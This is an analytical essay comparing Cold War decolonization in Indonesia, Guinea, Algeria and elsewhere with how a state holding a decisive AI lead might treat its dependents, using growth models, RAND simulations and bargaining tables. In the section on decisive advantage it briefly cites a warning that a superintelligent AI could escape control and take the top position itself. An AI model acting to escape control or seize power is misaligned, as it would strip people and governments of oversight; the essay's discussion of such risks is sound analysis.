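The nationalists Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta declared Indonesia independent on 17 August 1945, two days after Japan surrendered. Dutch forces returned after British troops arrived to disarm the Japanese. In November 1946 Dutch negotiators accepted the new Republic's authority over Java and Sumatra, within a planned federation under the Dutch crown, but the two sides soon quarrelled over what this meant. In July 1947 the Dutch army seized ports, plantations and oilfields in what the government called a "police action". The UN Security Council called for a ceasefire and set up a three-member committee, including an American, to mediate. In January 1948 the Republic signed a truce that left the Dutch holding most of what they had taken.

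At first the United States favoured the Dutch, a loyal ally whose economy it wanted to revive. Sukarno appealed to Washington in October 1945 and his prime minister in December, both without success. According to Gouda and Brocades Zaalberg's *American Foreign Policy and the End of Dutch Colonial Rule*, the Dutch East Indies was the only European colony included in the Marshall Plan, and the aid helped the Dutch keep up an economic blockade of the Republic. The Dutch also spent a $26 million American credit, meant for their army in Europe, on arms for use in Indonesia.

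The Dutch blockade left people in the Indonesian Republic short of food, cloth and medicine. Strikes spread through central Java in 1948, and Hatta's plan to discharge surplus soldiers angered the left. On 18 September communists seized power in Madiun. Sukarno told Indonesians by radio to choose between him and Musso, the communist leader, and the Republic's army crushed the uprising within weeks. Dutch diplomats had been warning Washington that the Republic was willing to take orders from Moscow, but American officials largely stopped believing them after Madiun.

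On 17 December 1948 George Kennan, who ran policy planning at the State Department, told the secretary of state, George Marshall, that the choice in Indonesia was between "Republican sovereignty or chaos", and that chaos would let the communists in. Two days later the Dutch army attacked the Indonesian Republic again, took its capital, Yogyakarta, and captured its leaders, Sukarno and Hatta. That month the Republic's envoy, Sumitro Djojohadikusumo, wrote to Marshall that American aid was paying for Dutch military operations, according to Merrill (2024) in *The inside story*. On 22 December the United States halted Marshall aid to the Indies, which had been allotted about $62 million, but continued aid to the Netherlands, NZPA's *Marshall Aid Halted* reported at the time.

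The Dutch now held the towns, but guerrillas moved freely in much of the countryside. In January 1949 the Security Council called on the Dutch to free the Republic's leaders and transfer sovereignty by July 1950. In Congress, Senator Owen Brewster proposed cutting off aid to the Netherlands. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) records that on 31 March Marshall's successor, Dean Acheson, told the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, that Congress might end economic aid. Acheson also said that without a settlement in Indonesia there was "no chance whatever" of money for military supplies. Stikker replied that his government might reconsider signing the North Atlantic Treaty. Acheson answered that the American promise of defence was valuable with or without the weapons, and Stikker signed four days later.

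In May the Dutch agreed to let the Republic's government return to Yogyakarta. A conference in The Hague settled the terms by 2 November, and the Netherlands transferred sovereignty on 27 December 1949.

Van der Eng (1988), in *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49*, disputes the common view that the threat to Marshall aid forced the Dutch out of Indonesia. The offer of aid in June 1947 did not prevent the first Dutch attack, and the apparent threat to withdraw it in December 1948 did not prevent the second. A summary by the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre adds that Dutch policy-makers came to think a settlement would protect Dutch business interests better than continued rule. Indonesia took over much of the colonial debt and at first recognised Dutch property rights.

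This shows that American aid did not deter the Dutch from attacking. It is weaker evidence about the settlement, because Acheson gave his warning three months after the second attack, when the Dutch were deciding whether to negotiate. Both explanations are probably right, since American pressure gave the Dutch more to lose by staying and the Indonesian guarantees reduced their losses from leaving.

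The Soviet Union offered the Indonesian Republic very little. Sukarno and Hatta benefited from American fear of what a long colonial war might produce, and from having defeated the communists.

### Trading rule for influence

Wm. Roger Louis and Ronald Robinson argue in *The Imperialism of Decolonization* (1994) that the United States propped up the British Empire after 1945 because it needed British bases and colonies as a barrier to communism. When colonial rule began to push nationalists towards Moscow, both governments came to prefer independence under leaders friendly to the West. Britain gave up formal rule for influence that increasingly depended on American money and consent. In their view, competition with the Soviet Union therefore changed the form of Western control more than its extent.

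The United States, though Britain's ally, influenced when and how Britain gave up control. In 1953 the two countries helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, who had nationalised the British oil company there. In the consortium that took over, the British company held 40 per cent and American companies another 40. In British Guiana, now Guyana, President Kennedy feared that the elected leader, the Marxist Cheddi Jagan, would create a second Cuba. He persuaded Britain to delay independence until it had changed the voting system and Jagan had lost office. When Britain attacked Suez in 1956 against American wishes, American financial pressure made it withdraw.

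Ghana fits this pattern for a few years after independence in 1957. Iandolo's (2012) *The rise and fall of the 'Soviet Model of Development'* describes how Soviet diplomats found a British general commanding the army and a London-based company selling the entire cocoa crop. The Soviet Union offered low-interest loans that borrowers could repay in local currency or in goods such as cocoa. But Britain and the United States made it clear that their own aid depended on Ghana keeping its distance from the socialist bloc. Nkrumah's government put off the Soviet request for an embassy until April 1959 and then limited its staff.

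In 1961, however, Nkrumah dismissed the British general and turned to Moscow for aid. Kennedy approved American loans for Ghana's Volta dam that December, partly to avoid leaving the country to the Soviet Union. A colonial governor could have refused Nkrumah, but Western governments now had to outbid a rival. Louis and Robinson describe the aims of London and Washington more accurately than the influence the two governments kept.

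### Guinea, 1958

In September 1958 de Gaulle let the voters of each French African territory choose between immediate independence and joining a new French Community. Sékou Touré, who led Guinea's government, publicly told him that Guineans preferred "poverty in liberty to riches in slavery", as Time's *Vive l'Independance!* reported. Only Guinea voted for independence, which it declared on 2 October.

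France withdrew its technicians, security forces, equipment, files and funds from Guinea, along with telephones and light sockets, according to Time's *Touré's Troubles*. At the end of 1959, Satterthwaite told his superiors in Washington that de Gaulle disliked Touré, but that France mainly feared the other territories would follow Guinea if it succeeded (*Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for African Affairs*). *The Postcolonial Cultural Transaction* argues that France was not simply punishing Guinea and that disagreements about cultural assistance shaped French conduct.

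France could make an example of Guinea only if no other country helped it. At French request, the United States waited a month before recognising the new state and did not have an ambassador there until July 1959. The Soviet bloc arrived first, and Moscow lent Guinea $35 million and China $25 million. Touré also visited Washington in October 1959 and left with a cultural agreement and the promise of a trade mission. By late 1961, according to Time's *Slap for Red Pals*, Guinea had more than 500 Russian advisers, and Czechs were managing the harbour at Conakry. In December 1961 Touré expelled the Soviet ambassador after accusing communist groups of plotting against him.

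Guineans voted to leave before either side in the Cold War had offered them anything, so rivalry did not cause the break. But because of that rivalry, the rest of French Africa saw that a territory could leave without being isolated. By December 1959 Senegal and Soudan (now Mali) were negotiating independence. Satterthwaite reported that France wanted them to sign agreements on continued association as they became independent, because Morocco had become reluctant to do so once it was free.

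Most of the French territories that became independent in 1960 signed agreements of this kind, and many kept French troops and a currency tied to the franc. Keese's *Building a new image of Africa* traces this approach to the shock of losing control of Guinea and Togo in 1958. The approach helps explain why France let go of territories that had voted only two years earlier to stay, since it could still get good terms from friendly leaders who had seen that other patrons were available.

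### Algeria at the United Nations

The FLN could not defeat the French army in Algeria, so it tried to make the war politically damaging for France's allies. Its representatives attended the conference of 29 Asian and African states at Bandung in April 1955. That September the UN General Assembly voted 28 to 27 to discuss Algeria, and the French delegation walked out, insisting that Algeria was a domestic matter. In December 1958 a resolution recognising Algerians' right to independence fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed. The United States, which had usually sided with France, abstained. Two years later the Assembly recognised Algeria's right to self-determination by 63 votes to 8, days after it had adopted Resolution 1514, which called for an end to colonialism.

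The FLN also had communist support to bargain with. In September 1958 it formed a provisional government in Cairo, which China recognised within days. American officials worried about losing all of North Africa. Tunisia, which sheltered FLN troops, wanted Western weapons, and in 1959 France asked the United States to suspend its deliveries. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the dispute shows that when American, British and French officials met that October, they accepted that Tunisia and Morocco needed arms from the West. If the West refused, the obvious alternative supplier was the Soviet bloc.

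Matthew Connelly argued in *A Diplomatic Revolution* (2002) that the FLN won its war mainly through diplomacy. He may give diplomacy too much credit, because de Gaulle never accepted the UN's authority over Algeria and had to deal with conscripts, settlers and mutinous generals whatever the General Assembly decided. The clearest effect of the FLN's diplomacy was the quarrel over American and British mediation that brought down the French cabinet in April 1958.

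### When rivalry tightens control

Ho Chi Minh, the communist who led the Vietnamese fight for independence, appealed to Washington in 1945 and got no answer. In January 1950 China and the Soviet Union recognised his government. The United States then recognised the government that France had set up under the former emperor Bao Dai, and began to help pay for the French war. By 1954 it was covering nearly four fifths of the cost. Fear of communism led the United States to pay France to stay in Vietnam, although it had pressed the Netherlands to leave Indonesia, where it expected non-communists to govern.

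In Guatemala, President Jacobo Árbenz took unused land from the American-owned United Fruit Company to redistribute it, and he accepted communist support. The United States refused to sell him weapons, so he bought some from Czechoslovakia, and they arrived in May 1954. American officials treated the shipment as proof of Soviet penetration. In June a few hundred exiles whom the CIA had armed and trained invaded from Honduras, with air support. The Guatemalan army would not fight for Árbenz, and he resigned within ten days. Much like Touré, he had looked for a second supplier, but Guatemala was close to the United States and the Soviet Union could not protect it.

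Soviet leaders acted in a similar way when Hungarians rose against communist rule in October 1956. On 30 October they decided to withdraw their troops, but reversed this the next day. Nikita Khrushchev argued that the West would take a withdrawal as weakness and add Hungary to its gains in Egypt, which Britain and France had just attacked. The American secretary of state had said publicly that the United States did not see Eastern European countries as potential military allies, but this did not reassure Soviet leaders. Soviet forces began crushing the rising on 4 November, and about 2,500 Hungarians died.

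Czechoslovakia's reforming leader, Alexander Dubček, promised in 1968 to stay in the Warsaw Pact. Soviet and allied troops invaded that August anyway. Under the Brezhnev Doctrine, Moscow then claimed a right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger. It also left a permanent garrison in Czechoslovakia, where it previously had none.

In the numerical example, the new state was certain to stay friendly. Suppose instead that it might later join the rival, in which case the metropole would lose the 8 and also suffer some damage. The table shows what the metropole can expect to keep when the rival offers 7.

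| Prospects after independence | Grant independence | Hold by force | Match the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state certain to stay friendly | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Even chance of joining the rival, with damage of 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 per cent chance of joining the rival, with damage of 40 | 2.6 | 4 | 3 |
| The same, but the rival's weapons raise the cost of force to 8 | 2.6 | 2 | 3 |

A metropole uses force if the new state is likely to change sides, as Washington believed Guatemala was. It also uses force if the new state will probably stay loyal but would do great harm by leaving. Czechoslovakia was such a case for Moscow because it lay between West Germany and the Soviet border. By 1989 Gorbachev no longer thought a non-communist government in Poland would endanger the Soviet Union, so he let Poland go.

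Force becomes less attractive to the metropole if the rival can arm the dependent. Chinese weapons and advisers did much to defeat France in Indochina, and American money only postponed the defeat. A very generous offer from a rival can endanger a dependent that the rival cannot defend. In the first row of the table, any offer above 8 would make force the metropole's best choice, because the aid needed to keep the new state friendly would cost too much.

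A patron may also value the metropole more than the dependent. The Kennedy administration criticised Portuguese rule in Africa in 1961, then softened its position because it wanted to keep its air base in the Azores.

### Did great powers make the new states?

A dependent's own nationalists may have mattered less than most accounts assume if great powers could free it or keep it in place. Tesser doubts that most of the unrest before independence was nationalist and argues that great powers and self-interested local elites played the leading part. In her account, all the major powers encouraged nation-making in their rivals' empires from 1815 onwards, most actively in Central Europe and the Balkans. During the First World War, they repeatedly promised autonomy or statehood to national groups for their own advantage. Local leaders often cared more about protecting their position than extending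 rights to others, and recognition gave them a state and often a foreign protector.

Tesser explains what followed with an argument from the sociologist Charles Tilly. A ruler who has to raise an army at home must bargain with the people who pay for it and serve in it, but a ruler defended by a foreign power can largely ignore them. New states could therefore be formally sovereign while remaining part of an informal empire, much as Louis and Robinson describe.

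Great-power decisions explain particularly well which claims to statehood succeeded, such as Greece's in the nineteenth century, and which failed, such as that of the Kurds, which briefly seemed to have a chance after the First World War. These decisions explain less about why a metropole had something to give up. Tesser concedes that committed nationalists made important contributions in some cases, and her book examines only selected cases from the early Cold War. In Indonesia the United States changed sides late, and by the time it recognised the new state, the Republic's supporters had been fighting the Dutch for four years.

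## What a decisive AI advantage is, and whether decline and rivalry would still act on its holder

Indonesia and Guinea gained bargaining power from superpower rivalry, and Britain retrenched after other economies had overtaken its own. A state with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence might face neither rivalry nor relative decline, depending on how large the lead is, how long it lasts and whether a second state shares it.

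### What makes a lead decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition from forthcoming work by Coates, which requires the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power "and to sustain that position indefinitely".

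Bostrom's definition describes what a state could do at one moment. A state could meet it, fail to use the advantage, and lose it a year later. Under the newer definition, a state whose rivals catch up never had a decisive advantage. Overstretch requires relative decline, so it cannot affect a holder under this definition. The useful question is therefore whether any real lead in AI would last.

Some people expect AI to give one state a decisive advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) reconstruct their reasoning in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. AI systems take over improving AI, so the leader's progress speeds up and its lead grows. The leader then uses these systems to develop weapons that can disable its opponents, perhaps along with missile defences good enough to stop nuclear retaliation. Finally, it forces other states to end their AI programmes, which makes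 its position permanent.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state with a decisive AI advantage could turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy. They also warn that an AI far more capable than people might escape control and take the top position itself, in which case no government would be left to decide whether to let a dependent go.

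A lead in AI could leave the world in one of three situations. One state could be so far ahead that no other can resist or replace it. Two states, most plausibly the United States and China, could be far ahead of everyone else but not of each other. Or one state could dominate for some years before others catch up.

### How one year's lag becomes an elevenfold gap

Tom Davidson's Forethought essay describes a way to become the single leader without attacking anyone. Economies have recently grown at a roughly constant rate, doubling about every thirty years, and countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks this would change with robots and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. An economy could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, so the growth rate would rise.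 He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

His illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k sets how strongly size feeds growth. At any moment the economy grows at the rate k·Y, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. A smaller economy follows the same path as a larger one, only later.

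Suppose the leader starts with an output of 100 and grows at 5 per cent a year, which makes k equal to 0.0005. The follower is exactly one year behind.

| Year | Leader's growth rate | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100 | 95 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10% | 200 | 182 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 20% | 400 | 333 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 50% | 1,000 | 667 | 1.5 |
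| 19 | 100% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 19.9 | 1,000% | 20,000 | 1,818 | 11 |

The follower is never more than a year behind. If both economies had kept growing at 5 per cent, the leader would have stayed about 1.05 times as large as the follower.

Output in the equation becomes infinite in year 20, so no economy could follow it all the way. Growth has to slow when technology approaches its limits or resources run short. If the leader stopped growing at 20,000, the follower would close the gap a year later. The elevenfold lead is therefore brief, and the leader has to use it before the follower catches up.

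Davidson suggests that a state that already produced 90 per cent of world output could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system's resources, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a state with a smaller lead could take more than its share.

### What the leader would have to do

Davidson tests his argument against several objections, and most of them turn into conditions that the leader would have to meet.

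The leader needs more than half of world output. Countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so if the United States stayed at its present quarter, the rest of the world could outgrow it. Davidson thinks the United States could pass one half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The comparison only works for the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from a third to about 2.7, because eight times a quarter is more than the whole world's output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

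A leader that stopped trading would also have to accept a temporary loss, since no country makes everything it needs. The United States depends on ASML, a Dutch company, for the machines that print the most advanced chips, and replacing them would mean rediscovering what ASML knows. Davidson replies that if an end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of world output and could recover quickly. It might not have to stop trading, because the threat could win it better terms. But ASML could refuse those terms and sell to whichever state came second.

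The hardest condition is to stop the technology from spreading, which would take a determined and coordinated effort. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, and their customers could train their own models on the answers they paid for and reverse-engineer the robots they bought. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by, for example, showing German workers how to build better robots in German factories, which would leave the new robots in Germany.

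Copying could be too slow to matter if the leader's AI developed products a hundred times faster than people can, while its rivals still relied on human engineers. A product might be obsolete before rivals had worked out how to make it. Rivals with AI almost as good as the leader's would not have this problem.

Davidson suggests two groups that might make the effort. One is a small faction that has seized power in the leading country and runs it through obedient AI. The other is an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian states, as an extension of existing limits on chip exports. He is unsure whether either would succeed.

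### When a lead lasts in RAND's simulations

Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models the same question with two blocs, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months. After that, the forces that close the gaps are either stronger or weaker than the forces that widen them.

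The gap between an AI leader and its followers closes because followers copy the leader's technology and because the leader runs out of new places to use AI. It can widen in three ways. Better AI may speed up the development of still better AI. Wider use may produce data that improves the AI, which leads to wider use. Higher income may pay for more data centres, which allow more AI use and raise income further.

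In the second route, if hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when β·ρ is larger than λₓ·λ_z. Here β is how much wider use improves quality, ρ is how much better quality widens use, and the two λs are the rates at which each gap would fade by itself. If both gaps fade at 20 per cent a year, λₓ·λ_z is 0.04. The lead then grows if β and ρ are both 0.3, because their product is 0.09, but fades if both are 0.1, because their product is 0.01.

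Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years, depending on whether investment responded quickly or slowly to differences in productivity.

| Head start | Quick investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
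| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start had been. In the other runs it kept growing, though often too slowly to reach a hundredfold.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma draws λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and a value above zero means that AI improves itself faster than others can copy it. About five eighths of the runs, or 2,500, therefore start with a self-reinforcing lead. Of these, 1,942 (about 78 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 82 (about 5 per cent) of the remaining 1,500 or so. The simulations mostly show that a lead lasts if AI can improve itself faster than others can copy it, and whether it can is the point in dispute.

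Followers also had less time when AI could improve itself. A shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. Sytsma also tested policies that a follower could adopt once the leader was five times richer. The strongest, which slowed the leader's research and hardware investment, prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-improving AI but in only 12 per cent with it.

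Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage is a capacity to dominate, and that whether it becomes political or military power is a separate question. The model also leaves out third countries and alliances, so it cannot show whether a dependent would find another patron.

### The nuclear limit

A state could outgrow every other economy and still be unable to defeat a nuclear power. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two analysts argue that even an AI-assisted first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would leave enough to do unacceptable damage. An arsenal of 600 warheads, for example, would still have 30. Rodriguez, who interviewed them, says they also point out that a state cannot rehearse such an attack on its real target, so its leaders could never be nearly certain of success. The political scientist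 James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find submarines or intercept every missile.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a large enough lead could overcome these obstacles. Researchers at OpenAI give a hypothetical example in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the technology would be decades ahead of anything the newest American missile submarines would otherwise face in their planned service lives. But a rival with good AI could also improve the ways submarines hide.

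This dispute matters less for dependents than it seems to. A nuclear arsenal that survives a first strike protects its owner, but it protects other countries only if the owner is willing to risk nuclear war for them. The Soviet Union did not take that risk for Guatemala in 1954. Russia or China could therefore remain impossible to conquer while one leader dominated most countries without nuclear weapons.

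### The lead in 2026

The present distribution of AI power is closest to the case of two leaders, with the United States ahead of China. The political scientist Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world bipolar. By his figures, in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, China had 15 per cent, and everyone else had 10 per cent. In 2024 American organisations released 40 notable models, Chinese organisations 15 and European organisations 3.

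These figures are more than a year old, and AI has changed quickly since. The consulting firm BCG (2026) compared countries again on capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and computing power, and found that the United States had kept its lead and was strongest in talent and investment. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* finds that 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones.

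In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how fast a lead in AI models can shrink. It released a model that anyone could download and run, and that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Since then American companies have still had the most capable models, while Chinese companies have spread slightly weaker and cheaper ones around the world. Sytsma's distinction between quality and use applies here, because a country can be behind in the best models and still catch up in how widely its industry uses them.

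Other countries have little prospect of joining the two leaders. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), concludes that no other state can realistically get independent access to every part of the AI supply chain, however much it spends.

### Would the holder become overstretched?

The first row of the table below shows the earlier example of overstretch, in which a metropole must match the arms spending of a faster-growing rival. The result reverses when the metropole grows faster.

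| Growth of metropole and rival | Defence burden at start | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropole 2%, rival 4% | 5% | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Metropole 10%, rival 4% | 5% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| The same for 20 years, then metropole 3%, rival 10% | 5% | 1.6% | 6.1% |

In the second row, one state has a lasting lead, and the cost of defending its dependents falls every year as a share of its income. Under Gilpin's and Kennedy's theories, such a state would face no pressure to leave. If there are two leaders, overstretch can still affect the one that grows more slowly, as it did the Soviet Union.

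The third row shows a closing lead. The metropole ends twelve times richer than it began, but its burden nearly quadruples in twenty years. If it had doubled its commitments while defence was cheap, the burden in year 40 would be about 12 per cent, higher than in the first row. A temporary lead could therefore produce a large empire followed by a rapid retreat.

A leader loses its lead largely because others copy it, as Gilpin described, and AI that trained workers in a dependent's factories would speed up the copying. To avoid decline, the leader would have to keep its best technology from its own dependents, which would also make them less productive.

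A leader that sees its lead shrinking may not retrench. Gilpin attributed Britain's seizure of African territory in the 1880s to its decline, and an AI leader would have a stronger reason to act early, since it might be able to stop others from catching up. It could also misjudge its position. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, so a government might retrench when it was not declining or fail to notice a real decline.

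### Would clients still have a second patron?

Competition for clients requires a second state with something to offer them. The table uses the earlier example, in which ruling a dependent is worth 10 to the metropole and friendly independence is worth 8, while the local leaders value independence at 4 and an unaided revolt at 1. AI could also lower the cost of force, which the table assumes falls from 6 to 1.

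| Situation | Grant independence | Hold by force | Pay local leaders to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader, no outside offer | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Two leaders, rival offers 7 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Two leaders, rival offers 7 and its weapons raise the cost of force to 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A metropole that is the only AI leader has no reason to give up control of its dependents. Money from a second leader doesn't change this as long as the metropole can easily use force. Letting go becomes the metropole's best choice only when the second leader can also make force difficult to use, by supplying weapons or defences that work against the metropole's AI. China and the United States could probably do this for each other's clients, at least while neither was far ahead of the other.

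Even with two leading AI powers, dependents might have little choice. According to BCG, the American and Chinese supply chains for AI are becoming incompatible, so a country that has built its industry and government on one would pay heavily to switch. In the example, if switching cost more than 5, the rival's offer of 7 would be worth less than 2 to the local leaders, and the metropole would do best to pay them and keep ruling.

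Rivalry might also lead the two leaders to guard some dependents more closely, as Moscow did with Czechoslovakia in 1968. The most likely candidates are places that supply something both leaders need, such as the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines, or Taiwan, which makes chips. Because these places are so important, a leader would give them generous terms as long as they stayed loyal, but would find it too dangerous to let them leave.

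If the AI lead were shrinking, the prospect of a second patron could weaken the leader's control before one appeared. Local officials who expected China or another power to catch up within five years might start to hedge, as Indian policemen did in 1946, and the leader would have to pay them more or replace them.

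## Whether holding dependents would still cost more than it returns

Past imperial powers could not easily replace local officials who had begun to hedge their loyalties, as Britain found in India. A state with a decisive AI advantage might hand much of those officials' work to machines, and the economic explanation for the end of empire would then look weaker. Gartzke and Rohner warned that conquest could return if raw materials became scarce, technology made occupation cheaper, or markets closed.

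### If growth makes occupation cheaper

In the model, m is how much of a gain in productivity, α, carries over into control of a population. Effort at home varies with α^(1−m), so productivity growth raises effort at home if m is below 1 and lowers it if m is above 1.

In the earlier hypothetical example, m was 0.5, and doubling productivity cut the effort going into conquest from 0.52 to 0.04. With m at 1.5, the same doubling raises it from 0.52 to 0.76. The table continues both cases, assuming that the dependent does not resist and that the metropole cannot take more than the dependent has.

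| Productivity, α | Conquest effort if m = 0.5 | Conquest effort if m = 1.5 | Share of the dependent's wealth taken if m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 76% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.52 | 100% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.18 | 100% |

In the last two rows, the metropole takes all of the dependent's wealth with less and less effort. Its garrison shrinks, so anyone who saw only the garrison would think the metropole was leaving.

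An m above 1 is a hard condition to meet, because AI would have to improve occupation by a larger factor than it improves work at home, where the same systems would be running factories and laboratories. If home productivity rose tenfold, occupiers would have to become more than ten times as effective. Capital also matters, since a growing leader would presumably build many machines. If its capital quadruples while its productivity doubles, conquest effort in the example falls to 0.04 even when m is 1.5.

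AI could also raise occupation effectiveness once, which in the model is a jump in k, the state of military technology, with no change in m. If k triples when α is 1 and m is 0.5, conquest effort rises from 0.04 to 0.89, then falls back to zero by the time productivity has grown about ninefold. That takes about 113 years at 2 per cent growth and 23 years at 10 per cent. In this case, a leader with a very fast-growing economy would let its dependents go within a generation.

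### Governing without collaborators

Collecting taxes is largely clerical work, which AI does well, though Gartzke and Rohner thought machines were of little use for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, lists reasons for states to automate their administration. AI systems may cost less than human bureaucrats in the long run and may be more predictable for rulers. Governments that keep relying on people may also fall behind those that do not.

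The paper is about states in general, but its reasons seem to apply more strongly to dependents, where the loyalty of local staff is the weak point. Unlike an Indian policeman in 1946, an AI system does not need to find its next employer, so rumours that the ruling power will leave early would not weaken the administration as long as the system obeys its owner. Robinson's theory of how empires end would then lose much of its force.

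Police work on the street is harder to automate than office work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but notes that they are improving rapidly. A metropole that automated only its offices would still depend on local police.

Robots good enough to do manual work would also take away the dependents' ability to strike, which the railway workers of French West Africa used in 1947–48. But those workers' claim to equal treatment rested on French citizenship, and such a claim costs more to meet when the gap in living standards is wider. If the citizens of a state leading in AI were twenty times richer than its dependents, equality would cost that state far more, relative to the dependents' own output, than it would have cost France. It would then have a good reason to let them go, or never to promise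 them equality.

Cheaper occupation could change the outcome even if it were not free. If the French empire had cost a tenth of what it did between 1946 and 1962, it would have taken about 0.3 per cent of GDP, less than in any earlier period that Cogneau and colleagues measured.

How far the price would fall is a guess. No state has yet governed a hostile population mainly by machine, so nobody can estimate m from experience. The occupied population would presumably have some AI too.

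### Soldiers who no longer come out of the workforce

AI could also undermine the model's assumption that a metropole has a fixed amount of effort, so that every soldier is a lost worker. This assumption may matter more than m.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why this limit has held so far. Machines have always needed people to work with them, so adding more machines eventually does little to raise output. If AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, the workforce could grow as fast as factories could build it. In the earlier example, with α at 1 and m at 0.5, conquest gets only 0.04 of one unit of effort. If machines double the total to 2 units, production at home still absorbs 0.96 and the remaining 1.04 goes into conquest, even though m is still below 1. The metropole's share of the dependent's wealth then rises from 51 to 68 per cent.

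An economist would object that machines sent to garrison dependents could be building more machines at home. If the stock of machines doubles every year this way, each machine sent abroad today leaves the leader with eight fewer machines three years from now. During the fastest growth, garrisons would be a terrible investment, and a leader that cared only about wealth would keep nearly all its machines at home.

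This objection holds as long as growth continues. When the home economy runs short of good sites, energy or ideas, an extra machine there adds little, so sending it abroad gives up little output. The danger to dependents might therefore come after the boom, if followers have not caught up by then.

### What a dependent would still have to offer

Much of what imperial powers gained from their colonies came from people's work, such as the harvests of underpaid African farmers and the campaigns of the Indian Army. A state with cheap machine labour would have much less use for such work. It might also have fewer customers in its dependents if competition from AI lowered people's earnings there.

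Land, minerals, energy and location would keep their value. Where labour and ideas are abundant, these four become the scarce inputs, and their owners can charge more for them. They would also be easier to exploit by force than before, because a boycott cannot close a machine-operated mine. In the model, doubling the wealth an occupier can seize has the same effect as doubling its occupation effectiveness. With α at 1 and m at 0.5, either change raises conquest effort from 0.04 to 0.76.

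Britain had a similar reason to hold on to Malaya after 1945, when it was short of dollars. But a rich state can usually buy what it needs. An AI leader that produced most of the world's output could outbid everyone else for copper or lithium. It would have a reason to seize a mine only if the owners refused to sell, a rival had secured the supply, or holding the territory had become cheaper than paying for the ore. The last of these would be new. A state can also rent a military base, as Britain agreed to do at Diego Garcia.

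The leader may also need less from abroad than this suggests. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which automated mining, farming and manufacturing make states more self-sufficient, and cheap solar power reduces their need to import energy.

The chip industry fits neither pattern, because its value lies largely in what its employees know. An occupier who took over ASML's buildings in the Netherlands would still need its engineers to cooperate. This protects the Dutch, but only until the leader's AI can replace the engineers. An occupation would then no longer destroy what made the country valuable, but the occupier would also have much less to gain from it.

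### What middle powers could bargain with

Several writers have asked what middle powers, countries with strong industries and institutions but no leading AI developers, could still trade for access to AI. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries cannot win the race to build the best AI but can compete to put it to use. They say this requires guaranteed access to imported AI and a position in the world economy that others cannot easily do without.

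Some countries supply what goes into AI, such as Dutch chip machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese chips. Leicht's 2026 essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery* adds factories in Germany, Italy and Japan and biotechnology plants in India, because somebody still has to make the robots and medicines that AI designs. Other countries can offer sites and electricity for data centres, and American developers are short of both. Leicht thinks the United States would find it hard to break such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for.

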